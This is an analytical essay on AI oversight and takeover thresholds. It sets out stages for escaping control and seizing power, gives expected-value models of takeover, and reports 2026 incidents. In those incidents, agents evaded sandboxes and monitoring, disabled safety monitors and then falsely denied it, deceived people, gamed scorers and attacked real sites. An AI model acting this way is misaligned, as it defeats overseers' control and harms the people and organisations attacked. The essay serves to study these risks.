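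Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better than its predecessors but is also better at avoiding monitoring. This compares Astra with earlier models, so it doesn't show how often Astra would get past OpenAI's safeguards. METR's finding about small, fragile rogue deployments also applied to agents inside Google and Meta.

On this evidence, the leading models of 2026 can probably get past basic oversight some of the time. They probably could not have kept up a complex plan against Anthropic's safeguards for months, since that would have required all these abilities to work together with very few mistakes. But neither the risk reports nor the published tests rule out that a model could get a single harmful act that needs little preparation past a company's current safeguards. Whether that puts the model over the subversion threshold depends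 on how much damage one act could do in its job.

### Whether oversight will keep working

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems is likely to change. In a personal comment on the work, Taylor called current oversight "pretty decent". He thought that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad, for example by reading their reasoning, but that this might be easy now compared with later. He expected the main difficulty to come from models that are better at subversion, know more about their own situation and do work that people find harder to understand.

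In December 2026, the institute found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

The amount of work to be checked is also growing. Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reported on a letter from the institute's leaders to the British prime minister, published on 30 November. According to the letter, the average OpenAI researcher was by then directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave more of the checking to other AI systems. The institute had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would keep more powerful systems under control, although it acknowledged that its forecasts were uncertain and that much of its data came from the developers.

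## What defeating humanity would require

Takeover capability is the ability to gain power that people could no longer take back. It depends on what everyone outside the AI's developer could do in response, which a control evaluation doesn't test.

### Definitions of takeover capability

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed a definition that accounts for how people could respond. He calls an AI takeover-capable when people could no longer prevent a plausible takeover, even if they made plausible interventions within a few months on the human-run institutions they know about. Warning the world is much less useful after that point, because the institutions that would act on the warning can no longer do enough.

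A rogue deployment inside one company can fall short of defeating humanity. Suppose nobody at the company can find the hidden copies of its coding agent, but a government could defeat them by sending in its own security specialists, isolating the servers and imposing better controls. On Greenblatt's account, the agent is then not takeover-capable, even if nobody has taken these steps yet.

Another participant in the same discussion suggested setting the bar at a more than 25% chance that the AIs themselves take over. People may help the AIs, sometimes mistakenly believing that the AIs are assisting them, but the AIs must end up with the power.

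The two definitions can give different results. For example, a rogue deployment might have a 30% chance of leading to a takeover if governments do nothing and a 2% chance if they step in (both figures are invented). Greenblatt's definition excludes it, since stepping in would work. The 25% bar replaces a vague word with a number, but applying it requires estimating how likely governments are to step in. If there is a 10% chance that they do, the overall chance of takeover is about 27%, which is over the bar. If there is a 50% chance, it is 16%, which is under.

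Greenblatt also counts an AI as takeover-capable if a group of people could use it to seize power almost immediately and then resist the same interventions. One objection was that if China were the only country able to build powerful AI, it is hard to see what would keep its chance of takeover below 25%, since in the long run it could build its own chip supply and put its data centres underground. Greenblatt replied that a delay counts as success. He was trying to identify the point at which aggressive intervention by many parties might already be too late.

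Joe Carlsmith distinguishes takeover by a single system far more capable than everyone else from takeover by many misaligned systems that together gain and keep power over people, even while they compete with one another. In the second case, no individual model needs to be able to take over alone, so testing one model at a time could miss the danger.

These definitions all concern what Bengio and colleagues call *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. They contrast it with *passive* loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that their control weakens. A passive loss might also be hard to reverse, but it doesn't require an AI that could win a conflict.

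Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, uses a much wider category because he wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that is good at AI research could therefore qualify even if it had no prospect of defeating humanity. Governments should already have acted by the time a model falls into Barnett's category, rather than waiting for one to reach Greenblatt's, when acting may no longer be enough.

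### Ability and motive

An AI that could take over might still have no reason to try. Carlsmith has set out the conditions that would have to hold for an AI to rationally seek takeover. Some are about ability and others about what the AI wants.

| Carlsmith's condition | What it means | Ability or motive |
|---|---|---|
| Planning capability | The AI can search for plans, compare them and carry them out | Ability |
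| Planning-driven behaviour | Its plans actually determine what it does in this case | Disposition |
| Coherent execution | It won't later switch to a conflicting priority and ruin the plan | Mostly ability |
| Search that includes takeover | It knows enough to see takeover as an option, and considers it | Both |
| Concern for outcomes | It wants to bring about some result in the world | Motive |
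| Long enough time horizon | It still cares about the result by the time a takeover would pay off | Motive |
| Satisfaction without takeover | How good its best harmless option is | Incentive |
| Ambition | How much it would value having taken over | Incentive |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | Incentive |
| Chance of success | How likely it thinks its best takeover plan is to work | Ability, relative to human defences |
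| Aversion to failure | How much it dislikes trying and failing | Incentive |

The classification in the last column is rough. For instance, the time horizon is a matter of motive, but the horizon an AI needs depends on its ability. An AI that has five minutes to fetch a coffee would gain nothing from a takeover that took a year, but it might gain something if it could take over in a minute.

Carlsmith treats the last five conditions as parts of something like an expected-value calculation. Let V be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about getting there. Let F be the value it places on a failed attempt, B the value of its best harmless option, and t its chance of success. Assuming V is greater than F, it prefers to try when

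tV + (1 − t)F > B, or t > (B − F) / (V − F).

If V is 100, F is 0 and B is 70, the AI needs a better than 70% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. An AI with a 30% chance would exceed the 25% threshold but still not make an attempt. If its harmless option were worth only 10, it would try at any chance above 10%. An AI that could gain most of what it wants lawfully, perhaps by selling its work to buy computing power, has a high B and therefore a strong reason not to risk a war.

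Carlsmith uses this framework to question an older argument for AI risk, which assumes an AI that can take over very easily and by many routes. With t close to 1, the condition reduces to V > B, and the AI's aversion to failure no longer matters. Having many routes also makes it easy for the AI to find one that violates none of its inhibitions. For a weaker AI, both the aversion to failure and the inhibitions matter again. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has produced one paperclip. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk of losing the paperclip, the plan would look much less attractive.

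A capability threshold leaves out motives and incentives, as the control approach does for subversion. Of the remaining abilities, coherent execution most clearly separates the threshold for subverting oversight from the threshold for defeating humanity. Sabotaging one code change might take an afternoon of consistent effort, but a takeover plan could require months of consistent effort across many copies of the AI while people actively try to interfere.

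### From an undetected act to irreversible power

After its first unnoticed act, an AI would have to get through at least four stages to reach a position that people cannot reverse. The stages may overlap, and an AI might attempt them in a different order, but each requires something that evading a monitor doesn't provide.

The first requirement is persistence, which means the agent has to keep running after people start looking for it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* divides autonomous replication into exfiltration, which means getting a copy out of the developer's systems, and adaptation, which means keeping the copy running when conditions change. Exfiltration looks easier. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000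 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it.

Adaptation requires the agent to find new servers, pass identity checks and recover when someone shuts it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identified this as the main shortfall. Models could already do many parts of replication, but they had trouble with identity checks, setting up lasting deployments and realistic security. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it completed tasks that take skilled humans that long about half the time. The survey estimated that replication would require a horizon of weeks. This was the situation in August 2025, and newer models complete considerably longer tasks.

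Persistence is already partly irreversible. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem, because ordinary training spreads many copies across many chips and saves more as it runs. Even an honest company could not easily prove to a rival government that it had deleted them all. But survival alone doesn't give a model power. A stored copy does nothing unless it is run, and Barnett notes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm.

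The agent next needs computing power to run many copies of itself, and money or influence to get things done outside a computer. Acquiring these resources and using them well takes commercial skill, persuasiveness, and technical ability. A few large data centres hold the great majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, so an agent confined to small clusters elsewhere would have only a small share of the total.

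The agent might do better to stay where the computers are. Greenblatt has suggested that if a company hands most of its work over to AIs, they could use much of its computing power unmonitored, because they would be writing more software than people could keep up with. In that case, skill at evading oversight would contribute directly to the second stage, though the agent would still depend on the company to pay for electricity.

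That dependence is the third obstacle. Power stations, cooling systems and chip factories all need people at present. An AI that loses human cooperation has to replace those people with robots or keep enough of them working for it through payment, deception or threats. Building a separate chip supply would be very hard. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using equipment from very few suppliers, and Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. An AI might manage for some years on existing chips, but it could not easily replace them or add more.

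Finally, the AI has to survive a coordinated response. Until then it may have relied on people not noticing its actions, or not agreeing on what they had noticed, but now it has to hold out against governments willing to cut off power, seize data centres and accept heavy economic losses. Stealth still helps. In the *Infinite Potential* exercises, run by the American policy research organisation RAND, participants simulated a meeting of senior US national security officials after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. They identified attribution as one of the main needs, since the international response depended on knowing who was responsible. An AI that could make its attack look like the work of a foreign state might turn its opponents against each other.

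If the governments do agree, the AI needs some combination of dispersal, physical defences and threats serious enough to deter them. Barnett cites another RAND report that considered extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground and trying to shut down the global internet. He thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding. The countermeasures would also do enormous damage to the people who used them, so a government might delay until it was too late. An AI that has reached this stage and would still win meets Greenblatt's definition.

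Barnett argues that nobody could reliably recognise the point of no return in advance. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a particular system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He concludes that governments should act early. Even if one doesn't accept his whole programme, a threshold based on the ability to defeat humanity is hard to apply, because nobody can test a system against the world's governments the way a company can test it against its own monitor.

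### Whether numbers alone could suffice

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could get through these stages without being cleverer than people. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks an AI with roughly the abilities of a skilled remote worker would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many copies of it. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that invents overwhelming weapons or manipulates people at will.

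He bases his estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparison, that is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same machines.

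The result depends heavily on the two inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million copies. The calculation also assumes that a cluster can run models as efficiently as it trains them.

More recent estimates for an earlier arrival date give fewer copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, based on projected cluster sizes for about 2027. A commenter in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, an online discussion of the essay, attributed the lower number to the world having less computing power at the earlier date, enough for perhaps tens of millions of AIs at best. But Amodei also expects each instance to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so a million instances would do as much work as 10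 million to 100 million people, at least when they don't have to wait for an experiment, a delivery or a slow computer program.

In response to the objection that people could unplug the servers, Karnofsky argues that AIs could establish an "AI headquarters", a property where they can operate safely. Human allies might rent it for them so that it looked like an ordinary business. The AIs might also take over a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs. From there they could make money, build equipment and recruit more people until attacking the site no longer looked worthwhile. Because they could use human helpers and remotely operated machines, they would not need bodies.

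Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, which would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with one another against people. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says that if there are only a few leading companies, and each runs a million copies of its best one to three models, the world has something like ten minds rather than millions. Copies of one model might cooperate far more easily than millions of strangers. But they would also share weaknesses, so a trap or shutdown method that works on one copy may work on all.

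Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. Competition between states could also make warnings harder to act on. A contributor to *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, which discusses Karnofsky's scenario, suggests that rivalry over chips and territory could push AI research into the military, making the military an obvious place for an AI headquarters to start.

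Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AIs will want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. His argument then makes the second stage look much easier, because an AI with access to a large cluster has a workforce from the start. It helps less with the third and fourth stages. Hundreds of millions of AIs working remotely would still need electricity, and his account of how they would get weapons and defend territory is speculative, as he acknowledges. His argument is also strongest if people have already put AIs in charge of companies, robots and military equipment. He considers a more cautious world dangerous too, since a single escaped AI would find plenty of computing power to rent, but that AI would have to get through the early stages with very few copies.

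### Extinction and loss of power

In 2025, RAND published a study of a narrower question, whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

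The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the climate. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads went off, some people would probably survive. An engineered pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not rule out extinction from engineered disease, but could not determine whether it was a likely risk.

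The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team concluded that making and releasing enough of certain very strong greenhouse gases could leave the planet uninhabitable, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental. The team also considered combinations of catastrophes, in which one completes the destruction that another started.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to succeed:

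- an objective to cause extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The first is a motive. Evading oversight is only part of the third, since hiding from a company's monitor is a much smaller task than concealing an industrial programme from international inspectors. The fourth is the obstacle that The Sociable explains most clearly. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would still have to find the survivors.

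The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to inform the public about such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND chose the wrong threshold. It says that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects, and gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million. An AI that gained control in a similar way could decide later whether to keep people alive, and could take as long as it liked to carry out the decision. The Observatory also doubts that an AI would need capable robots to spread a disease, since it might hire or persuade people to do it.

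One reader replied that this unfairly changes the question, because RAND had chosen to study only extinction. That defends the study, but not anyone who cites it as evidence that AI could not take over. The Rotterdam figure is weak evidence of how much strength an AI would need. The Dutch surrendered after relatively few deaths because the attacking army was already in the country and could clearly destroy more cities.

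The distinction changes what the AI has to be able to do. In *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, an online exchange about a paper, the paper's author says he mainly means perpetual oppression or extinction by "disempowerment". Perpetual oppression leaves people alive, and they can run power stations and repair servers. An AI that wanted only power would therefore not need Vermeer's fourth ability if it could make enough people cooperate, and it would not need to hunt down isolated survivors. But for as long as it wanted to stay in control, it would have to govern a population that might rebel.

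## What the incidents of 2026 show about evasion without takeover

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got past safeguards and acted against real companies and people. In the main public cases, people then stopped them. These incidents are the nearest thing to a field test of the subversion threshold, but they are a poor substitute for a control evaluation because most of the agents don't seem to have been trying to escape their overseers, and the safeguards were often weaker than those the same developers use elsewhere.

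### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

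The main safeguard was the sandbox, the isolated environment in which each agent worked. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied the classifiers and automated reviewers that protect its public products. It already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not that of the agents in these tests.

OpenAI was slow to detect what its agents were doing. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, during training. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the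 break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

By then, the agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

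The attack ended in stages, not through any single decision. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July. Some agents that lost their access waited for it to come back.

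The agents' aim was narrow. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to trick the automated scorer and sought clues in Hugging Face's systems about how it worked. METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified 97 as interested in the scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

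At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. The reasoning METR saw behind this was about fooling the scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs of agents planning to hide from people, but the agents didn't volunteer anything either. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

### The UK institute's July runs

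The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to apply elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions for others, and later agents used them.

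The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. No agent escaped a sandbox. The institute had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour.

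In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code in a public software project. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It added that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

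The agent was trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe there was no legitimate solution. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed, so that mistake can't be the whole explanation. The institute doesn't yet know whether the agent understood that the people were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, the case is still evidence of skill at deception but much weaker evidence of a willingness to deceive people.

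### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, two agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work inside the company. Nobody had loosened the safeguards for a test.

Reuters reported both cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, published by The Straits Times. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts because it had decided that an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, and later wrongly claimed that it had not. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that another agent had already told the Astra agent never to disable the monitor.

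Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that neither case led to a break-in at another company. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating. In the first case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received an alert. OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Press accounts don't say how long the alerts were off or who restored them.

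No automatic system stopped either agent. OpenAI already required an automated reviewer for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. The company had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched other, unmonitored AI work. It has since given the reviewer specific instructions to protect monitoring.

The damage was slight, but a developer that estimates R for a fixed set of safeguards has to allow for an agent that can change them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of harmful acts, but the agent can silence it unnoticed in 5% of attempts. The chance that a harmful act gets through is then

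0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%,

compared with 10% if the agent could not touch the monitor. If the developer improves the monitor so that it catches 99%, the figure falls only to about 6%. No improvement in the monitor's judgement can bring it below 5%. Beyond a certain point, it is more useful to take away the agent's permission to change the monitor.

### More cases in the autumn

Three other cases from September to November again involved agents in tests or training. During a training run in September, an OpenAI model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

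In October, a research company called Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 of them then probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a well-known mathematics test, for administrators' credentials and private test records. According to a Russian-language account, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the experimenters moved the agents to a copy of the site, but some noticed the switch and went back to the real one. Epoch AI detected the activity on its own. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

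*WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a separate incident at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. An agent gained access to an internal sales tool on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day and closed off the tool. A security researcher later came forward and said the agent had escaped from a sandbox during a benchmark test. WorkOS accepted that the researcher had not intended this.

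The time to detection varied enormously.

| Case | Monitoring in place | From first known unsanctioned act to detection | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | General security alerts | 68 days, or 8 from the start of the break-in | An unexplained end to many runs, Hugging Face's lockout, then OpenAI's shutdown |
| UK institute | General security monitoring | About 3 days | Staff ended all the runs |
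| WorkOS | The company's own view of its database traffic | 5 days | WorkOS closed off the tool |
| OpenAI training run, September | Monitoring designed for agents | Under 15 minutes | Staff stepped in while the run was under way |

Four cases are too few to measure the benefit of better monitoring, and the agents were attempting different things. Still, the difference between minutes and days is what one would expect if missing safeguards contributed a lot to the July incidents.

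### What follows for the subversion threshold

The agents that broke into Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI still took more than a week to notice the attack. A model with the same skills that tried to hide should have been able to go unnoticed for at least as long under the same safeguards. So R was already high in July 2026 for a sandbox with little monitoring, at least for harm on the scale of a serious break-in.

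The incident doesn't provide a success rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the message board shared their discoveries, so the 700 attackers can't be treated as 700 independent trials. The incident also doesn't show how the agents would have done against OpenAI's full safeguards, which they never faced.

OpenAI has tried to answer that question by replaying the recorded activity with its newer monitoring. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence about agents that write their plans down openly, as these did. METR found that even those that wanted to falsify the record of their actions showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a scheming model would have every reason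 to do. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be.

The evidence that people could stop the agents has a similar limit. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on other companies' servers but were running in OpenAI's tests, so the company could stop them by ending the tests. The agents never had to keep themselves running elsewhere while people searched for them, so nobody learned how well they could do that.

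The public record also leaves out any evasion that nobody noticed. Manifold Security, which specialises in securing AI agents, had counted 59 public incidents by 30 October. According to its figures in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median delay between the first action and disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The list therefore over-represents agents that were clumsy or conspicuous. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. A more careful group of agents might not leave tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read.

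### Loss of control or too much persistence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He argued that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure to the agents, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

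He is right under some definitions, including the EU Code's and a similar one from a United Nations scientific panel. For several days in July, agents moved through OpenAI's internal networks without the company's knowledge, so it could hardly direct or stop them. "A large part" may be an exaggeration, since OpenAI describes administrator access to one research cluster.

The competing interpretation is that these were contained failures by agents that wouldn't give up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on the day the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, warned that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The evidence from July fits this well. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents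 discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A settled wish to escape human control would probably not disappear so easily, unless the model had learned to behave better in settings where it expected people to be watching.

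The two interpretations differ partly because Russell's is about whether people were in control and the other is about why the agents acted as they did. An agent that is only trying too hard to finish its task can still cause a loss of control.

Russell's claim would be much stronger if operators had known what their agents were doing, tried to stop them and failed. The nearest example came in early July, when OpenAI closed one route and the agents soon found others. But OpenAI restarted the tests itself, without realising what it had been dealing with. Once it and Hugging Face understood the problem, they regained control within days. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, this looks like a deviation, the mildest category, unless the losses turn out to exceed about $1.4 billion.

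Judging the agents' motives requires asking whether their misbehaviour goes beyond the task. An over-persistent agent should misbehave mainly when it is stuck, and should hide things mainly from whatever could prevent it from getting a passing grade. Most of the Hugging Face evidence fits this pattern, but about a fifth of the 100 agents that METR analysed aimed to help their "peers" or the group, and some risked failing their own tasks to do so. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication may have resulted from training models to work in teams. That would be an innocent origin, but loyalty among agents is still a concern for monitoring, particularly if one agent's job is to report another.

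Another weakness in METR's evidence on motives is that GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR relied on the model because the transcripts were so long. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught any.

Persistence is a less obvious explanation for the October cases, because the work was routine and the monitor didn't prevent it. Both agents considered keeping the safeguards, then found reasons not to. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. The Astra agent's false denial fits a tendency to evade monitoring, but could also be a careless report of its work.

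The case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November looks least like persistence. After its context (the working memory for a task) was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but isn't sure. One set of unused scripts is very weak evidence that the agent had a hidden goal.

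OpenAI plans to investigate the October behaviour by running paired evaluations, rerunning agents from the same point many times, and examining the models' internal activity. In a paired test, the agent might do the same coding job twice, once where the inconvenient component is a safety monitor and once where it is an ordinary tool, such as one that records running times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents remove the ordinary tool in 6% of runs. If they also remove the monitor in about 6%, they are probably careless about what they delete. If they remove the monitor in 20%, something about being monitored is affecting their choices. An agent that recognises the test could keep the two rates equal on purpose, so finding a clear difference would be more informative than finding none.

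## How far apart the two thresholds are

OpenAI took eight days to notice the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but once both companies understood the problem, they regained control quickly. This suggests that a model that can subvert oversight may still be far from able to defeat humanity. The gap can seem wide if one compares what a model would need in order to do each of these things by itself, but narrow if one considers how an undetected act by one model could help a stronger model take over later.

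### The case for a wide gap

A model that subverts oversight has got past safeguards that one company designed and paid for, but it could still fail to take over, because it would have to withstand whatever everyone else might do once they noticed.

A chain of invented probabilities shows how much difference this could make. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing its first harmful act undetected. If it does, it has a 30% chance of keeping itself running when people start to look for it. If it survives the search, it has a 20% chance of acquiring enough computing power and money, and with those it has a 5% chance of outlasting a coordinated response. Its overall chance of taking over is

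0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

This agent gets past the monitors half the time but would take over in only about 0.15% of attempts. If its first act does serious harm, it is far over the subversion threshold under any reasonable limit. Its chance of takeover is below a limit of 1% but above a limit of 0.1%.

Today's models are also much better at some of the abilities the later stages require than at others. METR (2026) put time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time) at 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. An agent that writes excellent code may therefore be very bad at the physical work that keeps a data centre running.

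### When one ability drives every step

The multiplication is valid only if each number is the chance of success for an agent that has already got through the earlier stages. An agent that has fooled the monitors and survived a search is probably not typical, but someone who estimates the stages one at a time will probably imagine a typical agent at each.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is a much better strategist than its tests suggest. This strong version would have a 95%, 90%, 80% and 40% chance of passing the four stages, and the ordinary version about 45%, 23%, 13% and 1%. The averages over the two versions are still 50%, 30%, 20% and 5%, but multiplying them no longer gives the correct chance of passing all four stages.

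| Stage (all numbers invented) | Average chance of passing | Chance that a model reaching this stage is the strong version | Actual chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts undetected | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Keeps running | 30% | 19% | 36% |
| Acquires resources | 20% | 48% | 45% |
| Outlasts the response | 5% | 84% | 34% |
| All four | 0.15% | | 2.75% |

The true chance of takeover is about 18 times the simple product, and nearly all of that chance comes from the strong version. Each success is evidence that the model is more capable than its developer thought. So by the time it faces the world's governments, it is probably the strong version, and the 5% figure no longer applies.

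A shared ability also makes the product rise quickly from one model to the next. Suppose a successor to the original agent has chances of 80%, 60%, 50% and 20% of passing the four stages. Its chance of acting undetected is only 1.6 times as high as before, but its chance of takeover is 4.8%, or 32 times as high. A developer that tracked only how often its models beat the monitor could easily miss the increase in takeover risk.

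However, better planning cannot raise every number without limit. Planning alone doesn't build chip factories, and an agent that rents thousands of servers creates payment records that may expose it. The gap between the thresholds is widest if outlasting the response depends mainly on physical resources and human cooperation, and narrower if a sufficiently good strategist could get both. Nobody can test whether one could, so the last number in the chain deserves the least confidence.

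### The case for a narrow gap

A model working inside an AI company can do something small that makes it easier for a stronger system to take over later, rather than trying to take over immediately itself.

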